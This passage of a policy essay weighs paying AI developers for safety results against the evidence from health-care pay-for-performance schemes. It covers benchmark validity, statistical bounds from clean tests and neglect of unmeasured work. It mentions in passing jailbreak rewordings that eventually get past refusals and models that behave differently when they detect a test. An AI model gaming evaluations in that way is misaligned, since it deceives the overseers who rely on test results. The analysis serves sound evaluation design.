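*Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2019) directly compared the two kinds of payment in an experiment in rural Karnataka, in southern India. The researchers randomly assigned private maternity providers to three groups. In the final sample, 38 had contracts that paid for following World Health Organization guidelines, 53 had contracts that paid for good results, and 44 received the guidelines but no performance payment. The results contract covered hemorrhage after birth, pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), sepsis and newborn deaths. Both contracts paid at most about $2,700, slightly more than 15 percent of a specialist's salary.

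The researchers interviewed 2,895 mothers, about 21 per provider, rather than relying on the providers' own records. Most interviews took place within three weeks of the birth. The researchers also surveyed households near the clinics to check whether providers were hiding bad cases or sending risky patients elsewhere, which would have voided the contract, and found no sign of either.

Hemorrhage fell by about 21 percent under both contracts, and the other three results did not change. Providers in both groups mostly did the same things, such as stocking drugs that reduce bleeding. But the contracts that rewarded results paid an average of 56,812 rupees (about $1,033), while those that rewarded following the guidelines paid 13,850 rupees ($252).

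Luck probably explains part of that difference. Under the results contract, a provider received 15,000 rupees if no newborn died. At Karnataka's average death rate of 25 per 1,000 births, a provider with 21 births has a 59 percent chance of no deaths, so the expected payment is about 8,800 rupees without any improvement. The provider also received 850 rupees for each percentage point that the hemorrhage rate was below 35 percent, and lost nothing if it was above. With 21 mothers, a provider whose true rate stayed at 35 percent would earn roughly 3,500 rupees on average from chance variation. Together, these expected payments come to about 12,300 rupees, nearly as much as the average payment for following the guidelines. Mohanan and colleagues caution that they tried only one set of payment rates, so their experiment can't show which type of contract is more efficient in general.

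In theory, payment for results should suit skilled providers, who know which methods work, while payment for actions should work equally well for everyone. The 2019 version of the study supported this. Under the results contract, providers with advanced training in obstetrics reduced hemorrhage by 9 percentage points relative to those with basic training, and they reported trying new strategies. Skill made no difference under the guidelines contract. The published version (2021) says only that the more qualified providers "may have performed better" under the results contract. That caution seems right, since the comparison divides just 53 providers by skill.

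Another Indian experiment found that payment for results can work. Singh and Masters (2017), in *Impact of caregiver incentives on child health*, randomly assigned workers at 160 government childcare centers to different kinds of pay. When pay depended on the children's nutrition, the share of underweight children fell by about 5 percentage points over three months. Fixed bonuses cost less but had smaller and less certain effects.

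Like the skilled obstetricians, frontier developers know more about their work than any official who might write them a list of required actions, which favors paying them for results. But this is harder in AI safety than it was in Karnataka, where hemorrhage affected about a third of mothers and drugs to reduce it already existed. AI catastrophes are too rare to base payments on, and even the best developers can't be sure which precautions would prevent one.

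### Why death rates at small hospitals are mostly noise

Small hospitals have the same problem with luck as the Indian clinics. Suppose a hospital's heart attack patients have a true 12 percent risk of dying within 30 days. With n patients, chance alone gives the recorded death rate a standard deviation of √(0.12 × 0.88 / n). For 25 patients, that is 6.5 percentage points, so the hospital could easily record anything from no deaths to six, or 0 to 24 percent, without any change in its care. For 400 patients, the standard deviation is 1.6 points.

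Real differences between hospitals are often smaller than that. If true death rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, real differences account for only 5 percent of the variance in recorded rates among hospitals with 25 patients each, 46 percent among those with 400, and 77 percent among those with 1,600.

Death rates can vary widely between hospitals. In *Comparing hospital mortality*, death rates after hip fracture ranged from 0 to 33.3 percent across hospitals under one way of counting deaths, and from 1.6 to 12.8 percent under another. A bad year is also a poor predictor of the next year's results. In *A Combined Measure of Procedural Volume and Outcome to Assess Hospital Quality*, seven of 89 hospitals that performed colorectal cancer surgery failed a standard based on death rates in 2010. The next year, those seven had 36 percent more deaths than expected, with a margin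 of error from 7 percent fewer to 98 percent more. All three hospitals that were significantly worse than average in 2011 had passed the standard the year before.

Besides excluding hospitals with very few cases, Medicare pools three years of data to limit the problem in its scores for stroke deaths, according to *Association of short-term hospital-level outcome metrics with 1-year mortality and recurrence*. Medicare's statistical model also pulls a small hospital's score toward the average. In the example above, a hospital with 25 patients and a recorded death rate of 20 percent would get an estimate of about 12.4 percent. This adjustment protects the hospital from a penalty for bad luck, but it also means the hospital can hardly change its score by improving.

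An AI tester can get a precise score more easily than a hospital can, because running more tests is cheap and a hospital can't increase the number of heart attacks it treats. But more tests don't help if the score measures the wrong thing.

### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether AI safety benchmarks measured anything besides how capable a model was. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and commonsense reasoning, into one capability score per model, using the weighting that best captured the differences between models. They reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety score and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, zero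 means no relation, and −100 percent means the reverse order.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards | −31% |
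| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. By that standard, the first three benchmarks in the table were hardly distinguishable from tests of general ability. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study had this problem.

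It was hard to guess from the measures' descriptions which ones would track accuracy. For example, two common scores measure calibration, which is whether a model that claims 70 percent confidence is right 70 percent of the time. Among language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a 20.1 percent correlation. The Brier score also rewards right answers, so a more accurate model can do better on it without judging its own confidence any better. A government that paid for improvement in Brier scores would mostly be paying for accuracy.

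These models are more than two years old, and the correlations may have changed. A property that correlates highly with capability can still matter, since people are safer if a capable model gives them fewer false medical answers. But developers already have strong commercial reasons to make that improvement. Arbel argues that, for the same reason, they would gain little by diverting modest safety subsidies into capability research. That is a fair defense of a tax credit for safety research, but not of a prize for a high score, which a developer could win just by releasing its next model.

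A safety measure that is negatively correlated with capability causes a different problem. A prize for the lowest score on a test of biological weapons knowledge would tend to go to the weakest model. Funders could adjust for capability, as healthcare schemes adjust for how ill patients are, by paying for the difference between a model's score and the score predicted from its capability. But the prediction would be least reliable for the most capable models, because few or no other models would be comparable.

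### What newer work adds

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked more broadly at whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, using 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as is typical for "harmlessness". Only 53 percent offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

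*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two checks from social science that a government could run before paying anyone. First, tests of the same property should give similar results. If two tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests rank models in unrelated orders, at least one is measuring something else. Second, the results should differ from those of tests for other properties. Neither refusal test is much use as a separate measure of safety if both rank models in the same order as a mathematics exam.

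A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge. Sixteen had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The exam tests ability rather than safety, and the reviewers chose questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so other benchmarks may have fewer errors. But if even a few percent of a safety test's reference answers were wrong, those errors could determine who gets paid once most models score above 95%.

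A high average can also hide unreliable behavior, as Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, show with elementary tasks such as counting coffee mugs in a picture. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions and gave each question to each model six times. From the answers they calculated the chance of being right on one try, on four tries at the same question, and on four tries at all four questions in a group. These are the results for four of the 18 models, in percent:

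| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when it has to be right every time. Most of the drop comes from the variants rather than the repeats. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four questions. A tester who used only one question from such a group would miss the problem three times out of four.

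These figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. They also depend on the model's settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6 percent on the strictest measure at high reasoning effort and 35.3 percent at low. A payment rule would need to specify the setting, preferably the one customers get.

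Consistency matters more in refusing dangerous requests than in counting mugs, because someone who wants dangerous instructions can keep asking. If a model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests, and each rewording has an independent 2 percent chance of getting through, a person who tries 50 rewordings has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### What 10,000 clean tests can show

For rare harms, even a perfect score gives limited reassurance. Suppose a model passes every one of 10,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives p ≈ 0.0003, the upper limit of the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the result is compatible with as many as 300,000 failures in a billion similar uses.

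If a model passes every test, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests. The tests must also be independent. If a tester produces 10,000 prompts by changing the names in 100 templates, and the model treats every version of a template alike, the prompts count as only 100 tests and the upper limit is about 3 percent.

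The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose the tests omit a kind of use that makes up one in a thousand real uses, such as long conversations in a language the testers don't speak, and the model fails half the time there. A billion uses would then include 500,000 failures, even if the model never failed on anything resembling the tests. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. The bound also fails if the test questions were in the model's training data or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. And people who want to cause harm search for requests that work rather than choosing them at random.

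### Criteria for a measure worth paying for

Before a government pays for better scores on a measure, it needs evidence that raising the score reduces harm. A correlation isn't enough, as the heart attack measures showed. For common harms, a developer could give a safety improvement to a random half of its users and count the incidents in each half. If the improvement raises the benchmark score but doesn't reduce incidents, the benchmark is a bad basis for payment. This test isn't possible for rare catastrophes, so measures of catastrophic risk have to be justified by argument, and less money should depend on them.

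A model's capability alone should not explain its score. Anyone can check this by repeating Ren and colleagues' calculation on current models before setting a reward, and again each time the benchmark changes.

The payment rule determines how precise a measure has to be. If a certificate has a pass mark of 90 percent, a model whose true pass rate is 91 percent would fail a test of 500 independent items about one time in five, but would fail a test of 5,000 items less than one time in a hundred. A prize for first place can require even more precision, because the leading models may be only a fraction of a percentage point apart.

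The measure also has to be renewable, because a fixed test soon becomes too easy for new models. Kelly and colleagues wrote their first questions in May and June 2026 and kept only those that at least one of five leading models got wrong. By November, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on one try. Replacing questions takes work, since only 136 of 315 complete groups of questions passed checks for difficulty, ambiguity and errors. New questions also need to be about as hard as the old ones, or the same pass mark will be harder to reach in some years than in others.

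Of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied, tests of resistance to jailbreaks probably come closest to meeting these criteria. Misuse is a recognizable harm, more capable models did not automatically score better, and testers can keep writing new attacks. The weakness is that those attacks may not resemble the ones that determined people will use. A government could check this by paying outsiders to try to jailbreak models that have already passed.

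## Protecting the work that is not measured

Even a good measure covers only part of the work. If a government pays developers to make their models resist jailbreaks, the developers have less reason to put their best engineers on safety work that earns no subsidy. Economists described this danger in 1991, before any of the healthcare schemes discussed so far began. Healthcare providers did neglect work that earned no bonus, but mostly only a little, partly because many bonuses were too weak to change much.

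### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill basic skills and neglect what the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Standard economic models could not represent this objection because they gave the worker only one task.

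In the multitask model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and the principal who pays the agent can measure only some of them. The agent puts more effort into each task until the added burden would match the added reward. That burden depends on the agent's other work, since an extra hour on one task leaves less time and energy for the rest. The model also assumes that the agent does some work without a bonus, out of interest or conscience. A bonus for something else can reduce the effort that goes into this work.

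As an example, suppose a doctor puts effort a into a task that an insurer can measure and effort b into one that it can't. The doctor values both equally and gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of either. Effort costs (a² + b²)/2 + 0.5ab, and the last term makes the tasks compete. Without a bonus, the doctor stops where one more unit of either task would cost 1:

a + 0.5b = 1 and b + 0.5a = 1, so a = b = 0.67.

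The insurer now pays a bonus of 0.5 per unit of a. The right side of the first equation becomes 1.5, and the solution becomes a = 1.33 and b = 0.33. The doctor works harder overall but does half as much of the unpaid task, b. Performance as measured by the insurer doubles, but if a unit of b is worth three times as much to patients as a unit of a, the total value of the doctor's work falls from 2.67 to 2.33.

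The result reverses if doing one task makes the other easier, as when a nurse who calls patients about one test can book another during the same call. Changing the last term of the cost to −0.5ab represents this.

| | Paid task | Unpaid task | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks compete, no bonus | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Tasks compete, bonus of 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| Tasks help each other, no bonus | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
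| Tasks help each other, bonus of 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 9.67 |

When the tasks compete this strongly, the bonus does harm if the unpaid task is worth more than twice as much per unit as the paid one. If the last term were 0.2ab, the bonus would do harm only if the unpaid task were worth more than five times as much. So a designer needs to know how strongly the tasks compete and how much the unpaid task is worth, but can usually only guess at either.

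In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best bonus is the value of the paid task minus the value of the unpaid work that the bonus displaces, reduced further if the score is noisy and the agent dislikes risk. In the example with competing tasks, the difference is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the insurer does better with no bonus than with any bonus.

In their most extreme case, the agent cares only about total effort, not how it is divided, and the unmeasured task is essential. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all the effort to it, so a fixed wage is best even if the principal can measure that task perfectly. They suggest this is why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time. Delays are common and easy to measure, but a builder in a hurry might neglect the details.

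### What happened to unpaid care

The prediction held in a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues, found that a bonus for each item produced raised output but lowered quality, which earned no bonus. The evidence from medicine is less clear.

Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), in *Can you get what you pay for?*, studied medical groups in California. In 2002 PacifiCare, an insurer that supplied about 15 percent of the groups' income from fixed payments per patient, announced bonuses for reaching targets on five measures, worth up to about $30,000 a year to an average group. In 2003 PacifiCare and five other insurers began a joint scheme with bonuses roughly ten times as large. The researchers compared the California groups with groups in Washington and Oregon that reported the same measures to PacifiCare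 but could not earn bonuses.

The small bonuses had no clear effect on the paid measures. Under the larger ones, cervical cancer screening rose by 3.5 percentage points more in California in the first year and 6.0 points more in the second. Insurers did not pay bonuses for chlamydia screening at first, and it fell relative to the comparison groups, by 2.5 points under PacifiCare's bonuses and by 5.3 points in the first year of the joint scheme. After they began to, the gap shrank to 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

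Chlamydia screening, which was unpaid, didn't show the spillover that might have been expected. It concerns women's health, like two of the main paid measures, and groups that did well on it also tended to do well on cervical screening. An automatic reminder system could have helped with both. Mullen and colleagues suggest that groups didn't extend such improvements to an unpaid test because even a small extension takes some resources. So a designer can't assume that measures that moved together before payment will keep doing so afterward.

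Payment also seemed to affect the balance between different kinds of work. Most of the well-paid measures depended on finding patients and booking appointments, while use of the preferred antibiotics depended on doctors' prescribing decisions. PacifiCare paid for antibiotic use too, but it fell by about 3 points, perhaps because the pay was only about a tenth of that for measures in the joint scheme. Unpaid measures involving heart drugs hardly changed. With 14 measures and three periods, some differences would arise by chance. Mullen and colleagues conclude that the schemes caused neither a major improvement nor a notable disruption in care.

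*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English general practices to compare 23 indicators that the UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework paid for with 19 that it didn't. The shortfall that Ho and colleagues report in work that the scheme didn't pay for comes from this study. The study projected each indicator from its trend over the three years to March 2003, and the table shows the difference from that projection in percentage points.

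| | First year of payment | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Paid tests and record-keeping | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Paid prescribing and vaccination | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid tests and record-keeping | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Unpaid prescribing and vaccination | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Care that the scheme did not pay for still improved, but more slowly than the trend predicted, and some of the predictions were hard to meet. The share of patients with high blood pressure whose records included a blood sugar test rose from 25 percent to 46 percent in the two years before the cutoff, and was projected to reach 91 percent by the third year of payment. It reached 78 percent, which counts as a shortfall even though the share had tripled in six years.

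To test their method, Doran and colleagues used the first two years of data to predict the third and found only small errors. But predicting one year ahead is easier than predicting four, and they had no practices outside the scheme for comparison. Practices also did some unpaid work more often than projected. For example, they recorded the weight of patients with osteoarthritis 11.6 percentage points more often. The average shortfall of 5.6 points probably reflects some neglect of unpaid work, but it more likely overstates that neglect than understates it.

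In American hospitals, bonuses do not seem to have affected the care that earned none. *Pay for performance, quality of care, and outcomes in acute myocardial infarction* (Glickman, Ou and colleagues, 2007) compared 54 hospitals in the Premier demonstration with 446 others, using records of 105,383 patients with a common type of heart attack. Every six months, the odds that a patient received the recommended treatments that earned no bonus rose by 9 percent at the Premier hospitals and 8 percent at the others. For treatments that did earn a bonus, the odds rose by 23 percent and 17 percent. Both differences could be due to chance. This is only mildly reassuring, because a bonus that barely changes the care it rewards is unlikely to draw effort away from other care.

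Publishing scores can have similar effects to paying for them, because customers may leave providers that score badly. In 2002 Medicare began publishing some quality measures for every nursing home. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that the published measures improved while unpublished ones got worse. Nursing homes did not appear to cut the resources they put into quality, which suggests that they shifted effort toward the care that the published measures covered.

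Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Gregory Kruse studied the same policy in 2009 and found that nursing homes with high published scores also tended to improve on unpublished measures, while low-scoring homes improved less or got worse. Nursing hours were falling nationwide, and the high scorers cut them less. These findings can be consistent with Lu's, since an average decline can hide improvement at the stronger homes. If so, neglect of unmeasured work may be worst at providers that are already struggling and have to take staff from other work.

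### Why the results differ

The size of the incentive explains part of the pattern. Premier's small bonuses didn't affect care that earned no bonus, but under the UK framework's much larger payments, unrewarded work fell behind its earlier trend. Size can't be the whole explanation, because chlamydia screening began to slip in California while the bonuses were still small. The California groups may have been preparing for the larger scheme that the insurers had already announced.

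Whether unmeasured care improves probably also depends on how providers raise their scores. A hospital that improves infection control for patients covered by the scheme will protect others on the same ward. But a clinic that calls patients in from a list for one test needs another list to add a second. The possible spillover in England's Advancing Quality scheme would be like the hospital example.

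Time may also matter. In the UK, the shortfall in work the scheme did not pay for appeared only by the third year, so an evaluation after one year would have found no problem.

Reviews of this research show that concern about neglect of unmeasured work is widespread, but they don't settle how large the effect is. *Impact of reimbursement systems on patient care* (Wagenschieber and Blunck, 2024) examined 34 systematic reviews, some of which found neglect of measures that carried no payment. *Incentivizing performance in health care* (Li and Evans, 2022) identified "tunnel vision", or neglecting unmeasured work to focus on what is measured, as one of the most common complaints in 41 papers. But paperwork and low morale were more prominent in its analysis of interviews with 147 people involved in a performance scheme in Ontario.

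### Whether money weakens professional motives

In the doctor example, the bonus redirects effort without weakening the doctor's conscience. A separate worry is that payment changes people's motives, so that those who once did something because it was right come to do it only for the money.

Suppose the bonus lowers the doctor's satisfaction from 1 to 0.8 per unit of either task. When the tasks compete, effort becomes 1.2 on the paid task and 0.2 on the unpaid one, and total value falls to 1.8. If the insurer then cancels the bonus but the doctor's satisfaction stays at 0.8, total value recovers only to 2.13, below the 2.67 before the scheme began.

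Professional motives can be strong enough for this to matter. In a 2013 study, the economist Jonathan Kolstad used public report cards on heart surgeons in Pennsylvania to separate the effect of professional pride from that of profit. The cards showed surgeons how they compared with their peers, and could also affect how many patients they attracted. Surgeons responded about four times as strongly to the new information about their own performance as to the financial incentive. Since the report cards involved no bonuses, the study can't show whether bonuses weaken that pride, but it does suggest that publishing a fair comparison may sometimes achieve more than a payment would.

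Direct evidence of damage is limited. For *Reports of unintended consequences of financial incentives to improve management of hypertension*, Hysong, SoRelle and colleagues (2017) interviewed 65 staff at 12 Veterans Affairs medical centers during a randomized trial of bonuses for blood pressure care. Some feared that money would distort decisions, but nobody reported harm to a patient. Staff did report better record-keeping without better care, and one nurse had been inspired to learn more about hypertension. People may not notice or admit that money has changed their judgment, so interviews could miss some of the problem.

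In the same interviews, one doctor described colleagues who were so angry about administrators earning bonuses from the doctors' data entry that they talked about refusing to enter the data. Those bonuses were separate from the trial, but an AI prize could cause the same resentment if it went to the company and the safety staff received none of it.

UK family doctors had mixed reactions to the payments. *A pay for performance scheme in primary care*, a synthesis of interview studies, reports that payment drove behavior and that the extra income raised morale for some. One doctor said, "we're trying to get as much money out of them as we can". Still, if the payments had done lasting damage to doctors' motives, scores would probably have fallen further when payments ended than they had risen at the start. On matched indicators, the fall and the rise were about equal.

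### Safety work that has no accepted score

Much of the work that makes AI development safer doesn't show up in any benchmark result.

| Work | Why it is hard to score | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model | A skilled thief may leave no trace, so a clean record proves little | Who can copy the files, and whether hired attackers can reach them |
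| Using models safely inside the company | Outsiders usually see only the models that customers get | Logs of what the models did and who approved risky actions |
| Preventing rare catastrophic failures | There are almost no events to count, and clean tests set only a loose limit | Whether emergency plans exist and work in drills |
| Reporting incidents candidly | A low count can mean few incidents or little candor | A random sample of internal logs, compared with the reports |

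Incident reporting is the easiest of these to damage with a badly chosen reward. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents in a year. One looks carefully and reports 80, while the other looks carelessly and reports 20. If a government rewards low counts, it pays the careless developer. Paying per report instead would give both developers a reason to submit trivial incidents.

Developers also have stronger private reasons to do some kinds of work than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. Franchisees own the business, so they lose money if they chase quick sales and let it decline. Similarly, a developer loses a valuable asset if its weights are stolen, so it has some reason to protect them without a subsidy. It has less private reason to report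 an embarrassing incident, or to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people. A reward for benchmark scores is therefore more likely to displace those kinds of work than the protection of weights.

A public mission may not keep an organization from favoring the work that is measured. Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* found that nonprofit nursing homes shifted quality toward the published measures as much as for-profit homes did.

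Nobody seems to have measured whether safety scores have drawn AI developers away from unscored work. The effect could be small, because a company with plenty of money can hire more people, while a family doctor has only so many hours. It could also be large if the work depends on a few experienced researchers, or if several teams need the same model and computers in the weeks before a launch. Scored and unscored work probably overlap in part. For example, software that detects dangerous requests from customers might also help to monitor employees' use of a model, but it would do little to stop someone from copying the weights.

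To find out whether a reward draws effort away from unmeasured safety work, a funder would need figures for staff time and computing power by type of safety work, starting at least a year before the reward. Counting published research wouldn't be enough, since companies have good reasons to keep the details of their security private. A government could require companies to report the figures confidentially as a condition of joining the scheme, though they would be tempted to relabel work if they thought the figures might affect their payment.

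### Remedies and their costs

A smaller reward does less damage. If the doctor's bonus is 0.25 instead of 0.5, total value falls to 2.5 rather than 2.33. But the gain on the paid task also halves, and the hospital evidence suggests that small rewards often achieve nothing. When the unmeasured work is very valuable and competes strongly with the measured work, it may be best not to pay for the score at all.

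A designer can also measure more of the work. The UK framework started with so many indicators partly to keep doctors from focusing too narrowly, but that didn't prevent the shortfall in unpaid work. Each added measure also takes a share of the money and creates more paperwork. Officials in Tower Hamlets in east London instead let practices leave the framework for a local scheme that promoted more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024) report in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* that 29 of 36 practices switched, and that the change caused a small drop in performance on the national measures. Those measures can't show whether patients got better care in other ways.

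A government can reward a wide range of safety work without paying to measure all of it if it chooses at random which areas to assess. Suppose it has $10 million per developer and 20 areas to cover. It could assess every area and pay up to $500,000 for each, or draw five areas at the end of the year and pay up to $2 million for each. The expected payment for each area is up to $500,000 either way, but the draw requires only a quarter of the assessments. The government could then afford to make those assessments thorough, for example by hiring experts to try to steal the developer's model weights.

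The draw makes payments depend more on luck. A developer that does well in 10 of the 20 areas would earn $5 million if the government assessed them all. With the draw, it has about a 15 percent chance of earning $2 million or less. The draw also can't protect work that nobody knows how to assess.

Minimum duties are probably the best protection for work that an inspector can check but not grade. Suppose the insurer pays the bonus of 0.5 only if the doctor keeps effort on the other task at its old level of 0.67. The doctor puts 1.17 into the paid task, and total value rises from 2.67 without a bonus to 3.17. The doctor's net benefit is less than 4 percent lower than it would be under an unrestricted bonus. Similarly, an AI developer might have to restrict access to its weights, keep logs of internal use and report serious incidents within a fixed number of days before it could collect any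 reward for its benchmark scores.

Companies may meet the letter of the duty without serving its purpose. A rule that requires an incident report can't ensure that the report is candid, so inspectors would need access to internal records and the skill to interpret them. Companies would also have little reason to do more than the minimum.

Another option is to separate the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. An AI company could keep its security and incident teams on fixed budgets and salaries that don't depend on benchmark scores. The company would lose some of the benefit of shared work, and managers could still move money between teams unless the reward's conditions prevent it.

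Governments can also make it less profitable to neglect safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by limiting the rewards for competing activities. For a frontier developer, the strongest competing reward is probably the income from an early release. If every developer had to allow a month for safety work before a launch, none would lose customers to a rival that skipped it, and staff would have time for both scored and unscored work. But useful products would also arrive a month later, including those that didn't need the extra time.

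## Telling real improvement from a better score

A funder that follows all of this advice will still judge its scheme mainly by scores, and a score can improve while the work stays the same. Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program shows how hard it is to tell whether the work has improved. Researchers first considered the program a clear success, then spent a decade finding other explanations for most of the fall in readmissions. Hospitals probably gamed the measure to some extent, but two of the biggest explanations, a new claim form and chance, involved no gaming.

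### A success on paper

About one in five Medicare admissions leads to another within 30 days. Congress created the readmission penalties in March 2010. They took effect in October 2012, at first for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia.

Total penalties are small, but a single extra readmission can be expensive. The economist Atul Gupta explains the formula in Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?* Above the threshold, each 1 percent increase in a hospital's readmission rate adds a penalty of 1 percent of its revenue from that condition. Suppose a hospital treats 100 heart failure patients at $10,000 each, and 20 of them return. One more return is a 5 percent increase, so it costs the hospital 5 percent of $1 million, or $50,000, which is five times what Medicare pays for the stay.

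Early results suggested that hospitals had responded. *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues, 2016) followed 3,387 hospitals from 2007 to 2015. Readmission rates fell from 21.5 to 17.8 percent for the three conditions and from 15.3 to 13.1 percent for other conditions. Another study found that hospitals facing penalties improved more than those that escaped them.

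There were already reasons for caution. The fall began soon after Congress passed the law, well before Medicare announced the details of the penalty in August 2011. The penalized conditions improved by 3.7 percentage points and the others by 2.2, but the gap was proportionally smaller when measured against their starting rates, at 17 percent and 14 percent.

### More room on the claim form

Medicare's risk adjustment relies on the diagnoses that hospitals list on their claims. When hospitals list more diagnoses, their patients look sicker, so the predicted readmission rate rises and the adjusted rate falls, even if just as many patients return. Suppose a hospital's actual rate is 20 percent two years in a row, but its predicted rate rises from 20 to 21 percent. If the long-run average is also 20 percent, the adjusted rate drops from 20 percent to 20 × 20/21, or about 19 percent.

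In 2018, Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues attributed 63 percent of the reported reduction in readmissions to the way hospitals coded diagnoses, according to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*. The number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39 percent at hospitals subject to the program and by 20 percent at other hospitals. The researchers couldn't tell whether hospitals were exaggerating, had previously recorded too few diagnoses, or had sicker patients.

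A year later, *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, by Ody, Msall and colleagues, traced the change to a new version of the electronic form for Medicare claims. The old version had room for nine or ten diagnoses. The new one, which Medicare began encouraging hospitals to use in January 2011, had room for 25. The share of admissions listing nine or ten diagnoses fell from 81 percent in November 2010 to 15 percent in January 2011, when 70 percent listed eleven or more.

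To undo the effect, Ody and colleagues recalculated every patient's risk from the first nine diagnoses on each claim. This loses little information because hospitals tend to list the most serious diagnoses first. Adjusted readmissions fell 1.04 points a year faster than before the law when risk was based on all the diagnoses, but only 0.54 points a year faster when it was based on the first nine. Over the 30 months before penalties began, that reduces the extra decline from 2.6 points to 1.35.

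Deliberately exaggerating patients' illnesses would have been difficult in any case. Medicare's formula relies largely on diagnoses from the year before the scored admission and excludes many that appear only during that admission. A hospital would have had to inflate the records of patients' earlier visits without knowing which patients would be scored later.

Even the remaining 1.35 points may not be due to the penalties. Readmissions fell about as much at small rural hospitals exempt from the program, and readmissions for conditions without penalties fell about as much in proportion to their starting rates. Ody and colleagues conclude that the program either did nothing or reduced readmissions throughout the system by about half as much as earlier researchers thought.

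AI tests can have the same problem. If an AI model grades the replies, switching to a new version of that model can suddenly raise every developer's score. Before comparing scores from different years, a funder should have the new version grade a sample of the old replies.

### Hospitals that would have improved anyway

The finding that penalized hospitals improved most had a different weakness. Some of those hospitals had merely been unlucky, so their results would probably have improved even without a penalty, an effect called regression to the mean. In *Regression to the Mean in the Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, Joshi, Nuckols and colleagues tested how much this mattered. They sorted hospitals by their results in a period before the program existed, as if it had already started, then followed them for three years.

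The table shows their results for heart failure. Each figure is a hospital's readmissions divided by the expected number, so a figure above 1 would bring a penalty.

| | At the start | Over the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Real program, hospitals above 1 | 1.086 | 1.038 |
| Real program, other hospitals | 0.917 | 0.957 |
| Pretend program, hospitals above 1 | 1.089 | 1.044 |
| Pretend program, other hospitals | 0.915 | 0.948 |

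Hospitals with bad results improved by 0.048 under the real program and by 0.045 under the imaginary one. Joshi and colleagues calculate that regression to the mean explains 74 to 87 percent of the penalized hospitals' improvement across the three conditions. In *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, Ody and Cutler (2019) put the remaining difference between penalized and other hospitals at about 0.35 percentage points.

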